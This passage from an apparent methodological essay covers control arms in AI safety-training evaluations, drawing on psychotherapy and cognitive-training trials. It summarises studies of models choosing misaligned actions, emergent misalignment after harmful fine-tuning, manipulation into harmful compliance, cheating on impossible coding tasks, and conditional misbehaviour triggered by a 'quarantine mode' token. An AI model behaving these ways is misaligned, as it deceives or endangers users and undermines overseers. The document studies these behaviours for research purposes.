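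These null results don't show that error information is useless, and İşcan doesn't claim that they do. The real and placebo adapters had different outcomes on only four tasks, and the placebo solved three of them. The gates were also hard to pass. The prompt method needed a lead of five tasks over each placebo, which it would reach only a little more than half the time if its true advantage were exactly five. The experiment is better evidence that comparing with a baseline alone can mislead. Without the placebos, the prompt method's 10 successes against the baseline's 7 would have looked promising.

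İşcan also corrected two unfair comparisons. In a pilot, the placebo prompt omitted the programming task as well as the error information, so almost any real prompt would have beaten it. İşcan restored the task before the main experiment. In a separate analysis, a method that adaptively chose sampling settings had 12 attempts per task, while the fixed settings had 8. The adaptive method seemed to improve the average best score by 6 points (p = 0.01), but with 8 attempts each, the gain was 2 points (p = 0.20). Arms have to match in number of attempts at test time as well as in training.

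### What a control arm costs

The specific effect is often smaller than the total effect, which makes it more expensive to detect. If control training alone brings failures from 30% to 22%, the team has to distinguish 22% from 15%. The earlier formula for separate sets of prompts gives

n = (1.96√(2 × 0.185 × 0.815) + 0.84√(0.22 × 0.78 + 0.15 × 0.85))² / 0.07² ≈ 482 prompts per arm

Detecting the total effect required 121 prompts per arm. The specific effect is slightly less than half as large, so detecting it requires about four times as many prompts per arm, and the study now has a third arm. With 40 prompts per arm, the power is only about 12%. To reach 80% power at that sample size, the safety-trained model would have to lower the failure rate from 22% to about 2%.

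Giving both trained models the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed. If 12% of prompts improve relative to the control and 5% worsen, 270 prompts are enough. If 16% improve and 9% worsen, the team needs 398. The second case may be more realistic, because the two models come from separate training runs and may fail on different prompts by chance. If the prompts come in families of five with a correlation of 0.3 within each family, the two totals rise to about 590 and 880. The team would also need about six training runs per arm, by the earlier calculation.

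A control arm can also reduce the number of prompts needed. If neutral training raised the failure rate to 38%, then 57 prompts per arm would be enough to detect the difference from 15%. The team can't know which case applies until it has trained a control model, so a small pilot of that arm is useful for planning.

Requiring a significant result in both comparisons doesn't call for a stricter significance threshold, because one lucky result isn't enough to pass. But the overall power can't exceed that of the weaker comparison. With 482 prompts per arm, the team would almost certainly detect the total effect, so its chance of passing both comparisons would be close to the weaker one's power of 80%.

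The team could save money by training the control only after finding a significant total effect. It should then retest the safety-trained model on new prompts, because reusing a result selected for being significant would make the specific effect look too large.

### When a strict control is the wrong choice

A developer choosing between releasing the old model and the new one mainly needs to know the total effect. If the true failure rate has fallen by 15 points, users benefit just as much even if any fine-tuning would have produced 8 of those points. The right comparison is with the model they would otherwise release, which may be the old model with an improved system prompt. A study large enough to isolate the specific effect would delay the decision without changing it.

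The total effect can still mislead if the model fails less often because it has become less capable or refuses more requests. Domingues and colleagues measure capability, coherence and refusals directly. A developer can do the same with just the old and new models, without a strict control.

The specific effect matters when the developer is deciding whether to pay for more safety examples, or when researchers recommend a dataset to others. If neutral dialogues can produce 8 of the 15 points, paying experts to write safety examples is worthwhile only if the remaining 7 points justify the cost.

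A control can also be so strict that it includes part of what makes the intervention work. Suppose the safety examples help simply because they train the model on ethical dilemmas. A control with the same dilemmas but blander answers would provide much of the same benefit, so the estimated specific effect could be near zero even though the safety content works. Before building the control, the team should therefore write down which part of the intervention it thinks produces the benefit, then leave out that part and keep as much of the rest as possible. If the team can train only one control, neutral dialogues from the same pipeline are usually the best choice, because they match the format and author's style of the safety examples but contain no dilemmas.

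## What do human trials teach about non-specific controls?

Drug researchers can give some patients a sugar pill to separate a drug's chemical effects from the experience of being treated. Psychotherapy has no equivalent, because the treatment is a conversation. Cognitive training, in which people practise mental exercises for weeks, has none either. Researchers in both fields have had to choose among imperfect controls, and have run enough trials to measure how much the choice affects the result. AI researchers face a similar choice when they decide what to compare a safety-trained model with.

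### Controls without a sugar pill

According to *Psychotherapy and Placebos*, a placebo in a trial should imitate the treatment in everything except the ingredient that is supposed to help. To build one for psychotherapy, researchers would first have to agree on that ingredient. It could be a technique, such as questioning one's gloomy predictions, or it could be an hour a week with somebody who listens. If it is the technique, a control without the listening might leave out too much. Therapists also know which treatment they are giving, and patients can often guess which one they are getting.

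Trials therefore use several substitutes. This table's definitions of waiting list, no treatment and psychological placebo follow The Mental Elf's *It's all in the control group*, which summarizes a meta-analysis on the subject.

| Control | What participants receive |
|---|---|
| Waiting list | Nothing during the trial, but a promise of treatment afterwards |
| No treatment | Nothing, and no promise |
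| Usual care | Whatever care they would have had without the trial |
| Psychological placebo, or attention control | Sessions that the researchers consider inactive but present as potentially helpful, ideally as many and as long as in the real therapy |
| Supportive counselling | A therapist who listens and offers empathy but teaches no new skills |
| Active comparator | Another treatment that is thought to work |

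Usual care varies the most. It can mean anything from no treatment to specialised mental health care (*Care-as-usual control groups across different settings in randomized trials on psychotherapy*, 2021). Researchers often start with a waiting list or no treatment and move to stricter controls as a treatment develops. According to *Appropriate controls for digital therapeutic clinical trials*, less strict controls lead to larger measured effects.

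### One therapy, several controls

A meta-analysis combines the results of many trials, and a network meta-analysis also makes indirect comparisons. For example, if some trials compare a therapy with a waiting list and others compare the same therapy with a placebo, researchers can use those results to compare the waiting list with the placebo.

*Waiting list may be a nocebo condition in psychotherapy trials* (Furukawa, Noma and colleagues, 2014) applied this method to 49 trials of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) for depression, with 2,730 participants. CBT teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. *Different control conditions can produce different effect estimates in psychotherapy trials* (Michopoulos, Furukawa and colleagues, 2021) analysed 123 trials of CBT and related therapies, with 12,596 participants. A patient in these 123 trials counted as responding if their symptoms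 fell by at least half.

The table shows the odds ratio of response for CBT against each control. The odds are the number of patients who respond divided by the number who don't, and the odds ratio is the odds under CBT divided by the odds under the control. The figures for the larger set of trials come from a re-analysis by Nikolakopoulou, Chaimani and colleagues (2023), in *When does the placebo effect have an impact on network meta-analysis results?*

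| CBT compared with | 49 trials (95% interval) | 123 trials (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | 6.26 (3.90 to 10.1) | 4.59 (3.51 to 5.99) |
| No treatment | 2.36 (1.31 to 4.26) | 2.46 (1.81 to 3.33) |
| Psychological placebo | 1.65 (0.76 to 3.13) | 2.23 (1.41 to 3.52) |
| Placebo pill | not included | 1.70 (0.99 to 2.93) |

If 40% of CBT patients respond, the odds ratios from the larger set correspond to response rates of about 13% on a waiting list, 21% with no treatment, 23% with a psychological placebo and 28% with a placebo pill. Depending on the control, the same therapy would appear to help an extra 27, 19, 17 or 12 patients in every hundred.

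Only the waiting list clearly differs from the other controls. The odds ratio against no treatment was 1.44 (interval 0.79 to 2.64) for a placebo pill and 1.10 (0.64 to 1.89) for a psychological placebo. The 123 trials were not enough to show that either placebo was better than no treatment.

A waiting list seems to be worse than no treatment. Michopoulos and colleagues found that the odds of responding were 1.93 times as high for patients without treatment as for those on a waiting list (1.30 to 2.86). Furukawa and colleagues had earlier suggested that a waiting list may be a nocebo, an inactive condition that makes people worse. People who expect therapy in three months may be less likely to try other ways of getting better than people who expect none. However, the difference Furukawa and colleagues estimated, an odds ratio of 2.9, was no longer significant when they tried to adjust for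 publication bias, the tendency of favourable results to be published more often.

Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024), in *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, investigated where the difference comes from by comparing 333 trials that used either a waiting list or usual care as the control. Therapy had an effect of 0.95 (0.85 to 1.04) against a waiting list and 0.63 (0.55 to 0.71) against usual care, measured as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Patients in the therapy arms improved by similar amounts in both kinds of trial, 1.52 and 1.44 standard deviations. Patients in the control arms improved by 0.37 on a waiting list and 0.64 under usual care. Cuijpers and colleagues concluded that waiting lists inflate the effect by holding back improvement in the control group.

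The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The difference between the control arms was not significant after adjustment for publication bias (p = 0.25). The response rates don't fit the explanation very well either. In the waiting-list trials, 42% of patients responded with therapy and 16% on the waiting list. In the usual-care trials, the rates were 36% with therapy and 19% under usual care. Therapy's advantage was nine percentage points larger in the waiting-list trials, but the control arms account for only three of those points. Usual care can also include real treatment, which would make its patients improve more even if waiting did no harm.

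*Exploring the Moderating Effect of Control Group Type on Intervention Effectiveness* compared controls across 90 studies of school programmes to prevent anxiety and depression. Programmes for selected groups of pupils showed larger effects when compared with waiting lists than with other controls, but the type of control made no detectable difference for programmes offered to all pupils. Correcting every waiting-list result by the same factor would therefore be a mistake.

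### Supportive therapy and researcher allegiance

Supportive therapy controls for much more than a waiting list does, because it gives patients regular contact with a sympathetic therapist. Cuijpers, Driessen and colleagues analysed 31 studies of it in *The efficacy of non-directive supportive therapy for adult depression* (2012). Supportive therapy had an effect size of 0.58 (0.45 to 0.72) compared with controls such as waiting lists and usual care, and other therapies outperformed it by 0.20 (0.08 to 0.32).

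They used these results to divide patients' total improvement into three parts: 33.3% that also occurs in control groups, 49.6% from non-specific factors and 17.1% from specific ones. The last two percentages are in the same ratio as 0.58 and 0.20, which puts the total improvement at about 1.17 standard deviations, of which 0.39 would have happened in a control group.

As in the example of the safety-trained model, the split depends on the control. Supportive therapy reproduces about three quarters of the advantage that other therapies have over control groups (0.58 out of 0.78). In the network of 123 trials, a psychological placebo reproduces only about a tenth of CBT's advantage over no treatment, on the log odds ratio scale. The placebo estimate is very imprecise, and the two calculations use different baselines. But the controls themselves also differ. Researchers choose the content of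 a psychological placebo because they think it is inactive, whereas some therapists practise supportive therapy because they think it works.

The remaining difference of 0.20 may not be a specific effect. It disappeared when the 2012 study controlled for researcher allegiance, the researchers' prior belief that one treatment is better. A larger review of 48 trials, *Non-directive supportive therapy for depression* (2024), found a similar overall difference of 0.21, but mainly in comparisons where supportive therapy was the control. In the other 14 comparisons, the difference was 0.05, with an interval from 0.17 in favour of the other therapies to 0.07 in favour of supportive therapy. The review suggests that some researchers may have designed supportive therapy as an "intent-to-fail" treatment.

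That interval doesn't rule out a real disadvantage almost as large as the overall one. Some of the 14 comparisons may also come from researchers who favoured supportive therapy, in which case allegiance would have influenced the result in the opposite direction. Still, a control could end up weak without anyone intending it. Trials have often defined counselling poorly when they used it as a control for a preferred treatment, according to *The efficacy of individual humanistic experiential therapies for the treatment of depression*. A therapist with vague instructions and little training in the method will probably get worse results than one with a detailed manual.

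Researcher allegiance has a modest effect across psychotherapy as a whole. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* covers 30 meta-analyses with 240 trials. Odds ratios were 1.31 times as large (1.03 to 1.66) when the researchers had allegiance to the treatment. The difference doesn't prove bias, because researchers may favour a therapy they have seen work and may also deliver it better.

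*Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?* treats allegiance as an ordinary human tendency, not a deliberate attempt to skew results. One remedy it describes is a trial in which each treatment's supporters plan and supervise their own arm. Researchers can also match the arms more closely. The protocol *Interpersonal vs. supportive group psychotherapy for depression attributed to work stress* replaced usual care as the control with supportive group therapy of the same frequency and duration as the therapy under test, because a comparison with usual care could not have shown whether an effect came from the therapy's content or its greater intensity.

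### Training working memory

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind and work with it, as in mental arithmetic. People with better working memory tend to score higher on intelligence tests, so researchers hoped that training it would also raise intelligence. An improvement in abilities far from the trained task is called far transfer.

Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Hulme (2016), in *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence*, combined 145 comparisons from 87 publications. Immediately after training, participants did better on other tests of working memory. But the analysis found no convincing evidence of improvement in reasoning, verbal ability, reading or arithmetic when the control group had also done some form of training or activity. Against these active controls, *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* reports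 effects of about 0.8 standard deviations on tasks like the trained ones, 0.3 on other working-memory tasks and less than 0.1 on abilities further from the training.

One trial with two kinds of control illustrates what each does. In *Working memory training in healthy young adults*, people aged 18 to 40 trained online for six weeks on either working memory or processing speed (the active control), while a third group (the passive control) had no contact with the researchers. Both training groups improved at their own exercises. Scores on several tests of reasoning and memory also rose, but by similar amounts in all three groups, probably because everyone had taken the tests before. If the researchers had only compared scores before and after training, they would have mistaken this practice effect for a benefit of the training. The passive control was enough to reveal it. If only the trained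 participants had improved, the researchers would have needed the active control to find out whether working-memory exercises in particular were responsible.

Many studies lack a control for non-specific effects. *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies* reviewed 19 studies of healthy older adults and found that ten had no active control. Nine of those ten reported a positive result, and five of the nine reported far transfer. The training may have worked in some of them, but their designs can't separate the effect of its content from the effect of taking part.

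### Expectation and broken blinding

An active control can match the treatment in time and effort and still fail if participants expect less from it, as the psychologist Walter Boot and colleagues argued in 2013. Suppose one group practises memorising sequences and another does crosswords before both take a memory test. Participants can guess which activity should help, and those who expect to improve may try harder on the test. *Synthesizing the effects of mental simulation on behavior change*, which cites Boot and colleagues, notes that people who have to practise a psychological technique can reasonably guess that they are in the intervention group.

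Nikolakopoulou and colleagues express the problem as a simple model. Let μ be the effect of the treatment's content, *f* the change that would happen anyway, including the effect of being observed, and π the effect of expectation. Leaving out random error,

improvement in the treated arm = μ + *f* + π_A

improvement in the control arm = *f* + π_P

difference between the arms = μ + (π_A − π_P)

The natural change *f* cancels out when the two arms are compared, but the effect of expectation cancels out only if it is equal in both. If expectation contributes 0.5 standard deviations in the treated arm and 0.2 in the control arm, a treatment whose content does nothing will appear to have an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. Recruiting more participants makes this estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. Researchers can measure expectations directly, though only 4 of the 19 cognitive-training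 studies did.

Psychedelic trials have this problem even when the capsules look identical. Psilocybin, the active substance in magic mushrooms, alters perception for hours, so participants can usually tell whether they received a full dose. Those who notice the drug's effects may become more hopeful, and those who notice nothing may be disappointed, which widens the gap between π_A and π_P. Some trials have therefore given the control group niacin or a low dose of psilocybin, as *Control group outcomes in trials of psilocybin, SSRIs, or esketamine* describes. Niacin, a vitamin, can make the skin flush, but participants are unlikely to mistake that for a psychedelic experience.

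*Magnitude of response in treatment and control groups within psychedelic trials* (Meshkat et al., 2026) found moderate to large improvements in depression and post-traumatic stress in the control groups, and larger improvements in the treated groups. Expectation and psychological support may have caused the improvement in the control groups, but the trials could not test this directly. Post-traumatic stress improved more with inactive placebos than with active controls, although an active control should be more convincing. Other differences between the trials may explain this.

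Meshkat and colleagues recommend that trials routinely check both blinding and expectations. Trials usually check blinding by asking participants which arm they think they are in. It is best to ask before their symptoms have had time to change, because patients who recover may take that as a sign that they received the drug.

### Small pilots and small-study effects

Researchers often run a small pilot and use its estimated effect to plan the main trial. Suppose the true effect is 0.5 standard deviations, so the main trial needs 63 participants per arm for 80% power. If the pilot has 20 participants per arm, the standard error of its estimated effect is roughly √(2/20), or 0.32. If the pilot overestimates the effect by one standard error, the researchers will see 0.82 and plan a trial with 24 participants per arm, which has only about 41% power to detect the true effect. If it underestimates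 the effect by the same amount, they will see 0.18 and either plan for about 460 per arm or, more likely, abandon the trial.

*How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* calls pilot studies "next to worthless" for estimating effect sizes. *Should treatment effects be estimated in pilot and feasibility studies?* recommends leaving a pilot's estimated effect out of sample-size calculations. Researchers should instead base the sample size on the effect they need to be able to detect, which is a matter of judgement.

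Pilots are more useful for finding out whether a study is feasible, which *A tutorial on pilot studies* describes as their main purpose. Large enough pilots can also supply other numbers for planning. In simulations, *Sample size requirements to estimate key design parameters* found that estimating the rate of an event reasonably well takes 60 to 100 people per group. By that standard, the AI team could use a pilot to estimate how often its control model fails, but 40 prompts would be too few even if they were independent. The team should base the specific effect it plans for on the smallest improvement that would make the safety examples worth adding.

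Small trials can also distort a whole field. Their significant results usually exaggerate the true effect, and selective publication of those results is one reason smaller studies tend to report larger effects, a pattern known as small-study effects.

Statisticians look for the pattern with a funnel plot, which shows each trial's effect against its precision. Small trials should scatter evenly around the average, so a shortage of small trials with weak results suggests that some are missing. The trim-and-fill method estimates how many are missing and adds mirror images of the most extreme results. In the 333 depression trials, this lowered the overall effect from 0.77 to 0.43. The adjusted figure is only a rough guide, because small trials may show larger effects for reasons other than missing trials.

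One such reason is poorer blinding of the people who assess the patients. Nikolakopoulou and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation for the very lopsided funnel plot of the trials that Michopoulos and colleagues collected. Overall study quality also matters. According to *The effects of psychotherapy for adult depression are overestimated*, one extra patient benefited for every eight treated in high-quality studies, compared with one for every two in lower-quality studies.

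### How far the analogy goes

A language model stays the same if nobody updates its weights, but depressed patients often get better without treatment. In trials with an untreated arm, this spontaneous change accounted for about 35% of the treatment effect in depression, according to *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy*. Patients on waiting lists may also put off improving because they have been promised treatment later. An untrained model is therefore a cleaner "no treatment" arm than any group of patients, and waiting-list figures can't be used to correct the results of AI studies. The direction of change may differ too, since patients in control groups usually improve, whereas the neutral fine-tuning that Fraser and colleagues tested made models less safe.

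AI researchers can also start every arm from an exact copy of the same model, give all the arms the same prompts, and repeat the training with new seeds, none of which is possible with patients. But when training runs are cheap, researchers can also easily train many versions and publish only the best, which is how small-study effects arise.

The people who run the evaluation still have expectations, even if the model has none that matter here. A team may spend weeks improving its safety examples and tuning the training settings for them, then use the first set of neutral dialogues it generates as a control. This would resemble a trial with badly defined counselling in the control arm. To avoid this, the team could give both datasets the same amount of tuning, or ask a colleague who doubts the intervention to build the control.

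If CBT beats no treatment, the benefit might come from its techniques or from the therapist's attention. Similarly, a safety-trained model's improvement might come from the safety examples or from being fine-tuned at all. Improvement on prompts that resemble the training examples may also fail to carry over to other situations, as happened with working memory training.

A tie with an active control is just as easy to misread. Suppose the team's control-trained model fails on 7 of the 40 prompts and its safety-trained model on 6. The difference is 2.5 points, with a 95% interval of about −14 to 19 points even if the prompts are independent. The safety content might do nothing, make the model worse, or add the full 15 points the team first observed. The training as a whole may still have worked, since both models could be safer than the untrained one, just as both CBT and supportive therapy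 do better than no therapy. To show that the two trained models are about equally safe, the team would need to run a much larger test and decide beforehand how large a difference it could ignore.

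## What have language-model studies with non-specific controls found?

Few evaluations of safety training include a control model trained on something else. Such controls have sometimes become safer than the original model, sometimes less safe, and sometimes neither. Most of the recent examples concern midtraining, which comes after pretraining on a vast amount of general text and before the training that turns the model into an assistant. In midtraining, developers continue to train the model on ordinary documents, such as articles and stories, but choose or generate them for a purpose.

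### Book and Wikipedia snippets

In the 2021 OpenAI study *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on 80 questions with answers by a professional writer. Seventy questions covered broad topics such as history and technology, and ten covered sensitive subjects on which the model had done badly, such as what makes a person beautiful. The control models trained on 100 snippets from books and Wikipedia, with the same distribution of lengths as the answers. The test suite had the same layout as the team's, with five prompts in each of eight sensitive categories, and every model wrote three completions per prompt. Software scored the toxicity of each completion, and three people who didn't know which model had written it rated how well it matched the intended values.

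The control models were less toxic than the untrained models but more toxic than those trained on the 80 answers. Some of the improvement therefore came from further training on decent prose, and anyone comparing only with the untrained models would have attributed all of it to the answers. But when describing people of different races, the control models used derogatory words much as the untrained ones did.

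The control doesn't rule out an effect of format. The 80 answers and the 40 test prompts were in question-and-answer form, but the snippets weren't, and some probably broke off mid-sentence. GPT-3 had not been trained as an assistant, so it might continue a provocative question with an angry forum post. A model that had learned to answer questions calmly would seem less toxic even if it had learned nothing about values. A better control would have been 80 answers by the same writer on harmless subjects, and training on just the 70 broad answers would have come close. Solaiman and Dennison also revised their training answers after a validation test, an advantage that random snippets couldn't have.

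Training on the 80 answers helped at every size from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and it helped the largest models most. A lucky training run is unlikely to explain an improvement at every size. But every size used the same 80 answers and 40 prompts, so repeating the test across sizes doesn't show whether the training would help on other prompts.

### Documents about good and bad AI conduct

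Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, asked whether models behave badly partly because their training text contains so much about AIs behaving badly. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations made up about 1% of the training text. The AIs chose the aligned action in one model's documents and the misaligned action in the other's.

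The test had 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in 2,671 of these questions but not the other 1,503. Before any training as assistants, the models chose the misaligned answer at these rates:

| Training text | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
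| Web text and documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text and documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

No model received synthetic documents on a neutral subject. The misaligned documents can partly serve as this control because they share a format, a topic and generating models with the aligned documents. If such documents lowered misalignment regardless of the conduct they described, the third model would also have improved. It did not, so the described conduct mattered at this stage.

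When Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same training as assistants, the model trained with the misaligned documents now chose the misaligned answer less often than the model trained on ordinary web text. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained with the aligned documents still did best, choosing the misaligned answer 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the web-text model.

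OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) found a similar reversal. The researchers midtrained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of the aligned documents, about 340 million tokens. A second copy trained on 230,000 misaligned documents, and a third skipped midtraining. All three then went through the same reasoning training, which covered mathematics, coding and similar tasks but not safety.

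On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the model midtrained on aligned documents did best and the one midtrained on misaligned documents did worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on scenarios the documents didn't cover. In seven chat tests, on topics such as deception, blackmail and compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models, both midtrained models did at least as well as the third model every time. They differed noticeably from each other on only two of these tests, and on one of those the model midtrained on misaligned documents did better. On agentic tests, in which the model could cheat on impossible coding tasks or secretly break rules, the three models' average scores didn't differ significantly.

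If the team had tested only the aligned documents and the third model, it would have reported that describing good conduct improves behaviour in chat. The results from the misaligned arm make this explanation doubtful. OpenAI's researchers say they have no good explanation, but they hypothesise that both sets of documents may make alignment failures more salient to the model, which then learns good conduct more efficiently during reinforcement learning (training that rewards good responses).

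A neutral arm would have tested the salience hypothesis, for example a fourth copy of the model trained on 340 million tokens of synthetic stories and articles about gardening. If that copy had done as well in chat as the other midtrained models, any midtraining of this form would have been enough, whatever its topic. If it had done no better than the model that skipped midtraining, the salience hypothesis would be more plausible. The midtrained models might also have become better at recognising tests, and the experiment had no control for this.

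Each condition also had only one run. The midtrained models equalled or beat the baseline on seven tests, but these results are not independent because they all use the same baseline model. If that model happened to turn out somewhat worse than usual, both midtrained models would look better on every test. The similar result in Tice and colleagues' study makes an unusually weak baseline a less likely explanation, although the two studies used documents from the same collection.

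### Unrelated text

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, included a control arm trained on unrelated text. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of seven rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained one set of models on documents about clerks who follow the charter, and the control models on the same number of tokens of ordinary documents from a public pretraining collection. Both sets then received the same fine-tuning, which included examples of correct assignments that demonstrated five of the seven rules.

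The control models learned the five demonstrated rules as well as the charter models did, but they followed the two rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated less often. GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, followed those two rules 19% of the time after control training and 53% after training on text about the charter. For Gemma 3 27B, the rates were 26% and 37%.

If the test had covered only the demonstrated rules, the charter models' high scores would have seemed to prove that midtraining works, but comparing them with a control would have suggested that it added nothing. The documents' contribution could be seen only in situations beyond the fine-tuning examples, where they helped, but not enough to rely on. When Baines and colleagues replaced the documents' example decisions on those two rules with descriptions of the same total length, the gains shrank in both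 models.

The control rules out an effect of extra training tokens alone, but not a benefit from earlier exposure to the fictional world, whose ports, crews and terms were new to the control models at fine-tuning. A stricter control would have used documents about the same sea trade that omitted the two rules. The natural text in the control was also probably closer to the models' earlier training data, in which case it changed their weights less.

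Most conditions had a single seed. The 34-point gain in GLM is well above the 16-point limit calculated earlier for one run per arm, but the 11-point gain in Gemma is below it. That limit assumes a standard deviation of 4 points between runs, which may not hold for this task.

Matching the dose was also difficult in a later experiment with another Gemma model, where the charter model trained on 190 million tokens and the control on 50 million. The charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points after ordinary fine-tuning, but by only 8 points over the control after reinforcement learning. The larger dose should have favored the charter model, so the mismatch doesn't explain the small gain after reinforcement learning, but it makes the size of both gains harder to interpret.

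### Synthetic documents on another subject

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic documents that associate AI assistants with compassion for animals. The control documents came from a matched pipeline but were about urban density, another topic with political overtones. On 26 questions about animal welfare, the model trained on the animal documents scored 55.7% and the control model scored 44.8% (p ≈ 0.001). The animal documents also raised scores on 15 questions about compassion and related conduct towards humans, although the documents never mentioned humans.

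The model answered each question 30 times, so the standard error of a typical score was only about 0.3 points. The p-value implies a standard error of around 3.3 points for the difference, so it presumably reflects variation between questions as well, but it may not reflect variation between training runs. Including that variation, with one run per arm and the same 4-point standard deviation as before, would raise the standard error to √(3.3² + 4² + 4²), or 6.6 points, and the p-value to about 0.10.

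In the same study, animal-welfare scores also rose after training that had nothing to do with animals. Fine-tuning the base model on general instructions raised its score from 10.2% to between 17% and 20%, probably because it became better at answering questions of any kind. In another experiment, a model already trained on question-and-answer pairs about animals went from 40.4% to 51.7% after further training on 5,000 examples of ordinary instructions. This 11-point rise is as large as the advantage of the animal documents over the urban ones.

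The choice of language model that writes the documents also matters. With identical templates, documents from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led to a score of 46.7%, compared with 37.3% for Grok-4-Fast and 38.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the gap may be chance. But if one model had written the animal documents and another the urban ones, the difference between those models could have accounted for most of the apparent effect.

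Brazilek and Tidmarsh call for an arm with random content, since one control topic can't represent every other topic. They also acknowledge that they didn't correct for multiple comparisons. Their largest contrast, 76.8% for documents against 40.4% for question-and-answer pairs, doesn't fairly compare the two formats because the document model trained on about 27 times as many relevant tokens.

### A control that lowered safety

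*Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) used a more carefully designed control than any of the studies above. Claude Opus 5 wrote about 18,000 stories and advice conversations based on Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a long statement of the values the model should have. For the control, another Claude model wrote a handbook about careful work, similar to the constitution in structure and tone. The handbook had sections on subjects such as thoroughness and correcting mistakes, but nothing about ethics, honesty or harm. A nearly identical process turned it into another 18,000 stories and conversations, and each collection had about 45 million tokens.

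They also matched the style. In the control, 60% of system prompts opened with the words "This assistant", compared with 11% in the constitution data, so they removed records until the rates were equal. They then trained adapters and steering vectors on each collection, with three seeds for their main model, Qwen3.5-4B.

The control training made the model easier to manipulate into fulfilling harmful requests, while training on the constitution made it harder. The control training also sharply reduced needless refusals of harmless requests. The simplest explanation is that it made the model more compliant in general. Although the handbook had no moral content, the control data included about 2,000 conversations of an assistant helping with ordinary tasks such as gardening or planning a trip. A model can learn from these that it should do what people ask.

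Lowet and Kurzeja subtracted the control adapter's weights from those of the constitution adapter, hoping to cancel the effects of style and format and keep those of the values. Constitution training raised the model's success rate in resisting multi-turn manipulation attempts by about 15 percentage points, and the subtracted version raised it by about 30. But the subtracted versions also refused more harmless requests than the original model did, probably because the subtraction also removed the control's general tendency to help.

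Lowet and Kurzeja stopped each training run, including the control runs, when it no longer improved predictions on a held-out sample of the constitution data. Every constitution run went through its data 16 times, and every control run stopped earlier. They wanted the control to learn only what the two collections had in common. That makes sense for subtraction, but it means that a difference between the arms could reflect the amount of training as well as the content. They also chose the learning rate on constitution data alone. Longer training on the control data might have weakened the defences further, so the difference between the arms could be either too small or too large. Results for three other model families were somewhat smaller and more variable, with one seed each.

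### Harmless training as a remedy

Control training can also make a model safer, particularly if harmful fine-tuning has just made it misaligned. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) produced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1 and two open models, then tried to reverse it by teaching the models to recognise their own writing, on the theory that this would restore the models' sense of who they are. For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies on 2,000 examples of correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general-knowledge questions.

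In GPT-4.1, self-recognition training and the three comparison kinds of training all reduced the average misalignment score from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, close to the original model's 0.03. On Qwen2.5-32B, training on correct advice worked best and self-recognition training worst. The GPT-4.1 result is better evidence that many kinds of harmless training undo emergent misalignment than it is for the theory about identity. Without the comparison arms, it would have looked like strong support for that theory.

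The same data had different effects when used before the harmful fine-tuning instead of after it. When used before, self-recognition training was the only kind that improved all four misalignment measures in GPT-4.1. Correct financial and medical advice improved some measures but made GPT-4.1 less truthful, and in Qwen they made later fine-tuning on risky financial advice more harmful. Correct medical advice beat self-recognition in one case on the third model, but self-recognition never made results much worse. The study used five seeds, so a single unlucky run can't explain these differences.

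Tagade and colleagues also mixed harmless examples into the harmful data. They compared ordinary instructions with "self-reports", a model's answers to questions about itself, at proportions from 1% to 33%. The comparison controls well for dilution because both kinds of example reduce the share of harmful data equally. In GPT-4.1, self-reports reduced misalignment more than ordinary instructions did. But self-reports are written in the first person, and the comparison can't show whether first-person answers on any other subject would have helped as much.

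Another arm kept the format and texts of the self-recognition task but used random labels, so the correct answer no longer depended on who had written the text. This control made the misalignment from harmful fine-tuning worse. If Tagade and colleagues had compared self-recognition only with random labels, they would have counted the harm done by the labels as a benefit of self-recognition.

Their results are relevant to an earlier project that had no such control. In *Reproduction, Extension & Mitigations*, Tennant, Timm and colleagues made a Llama model misaligned by fine-tuning it on dangerous medical advice during a week at ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers. They then fine-tuned it on optimistic questions and answers about the future of AI, and its answers returned to about their original level of alignment. This fits the idea that models behave better after reading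 good things about AI, but a commenter objected that text unrelated to AI might have had the same effect by making the model forget its harmful training. Tagade and colleagues' findings make that a serious possibility, though they come from other models. The model was also trained on the optimistic data four times and on the harmful data only once, which would have helped it forget.

### A harmless version of the same lesson

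O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, divided an intervention into finer parts. They invented a token for a quarantine mode and midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about AIs that misbehave in this mode but act normally outside it. They then fine-tuned the model on risky advice, with a system prompt saying that it was in quarantine mode, and tested it without that prompt. As with inoculation prompting, they hoped that the model would stop misbehaving when the prompt was removed.

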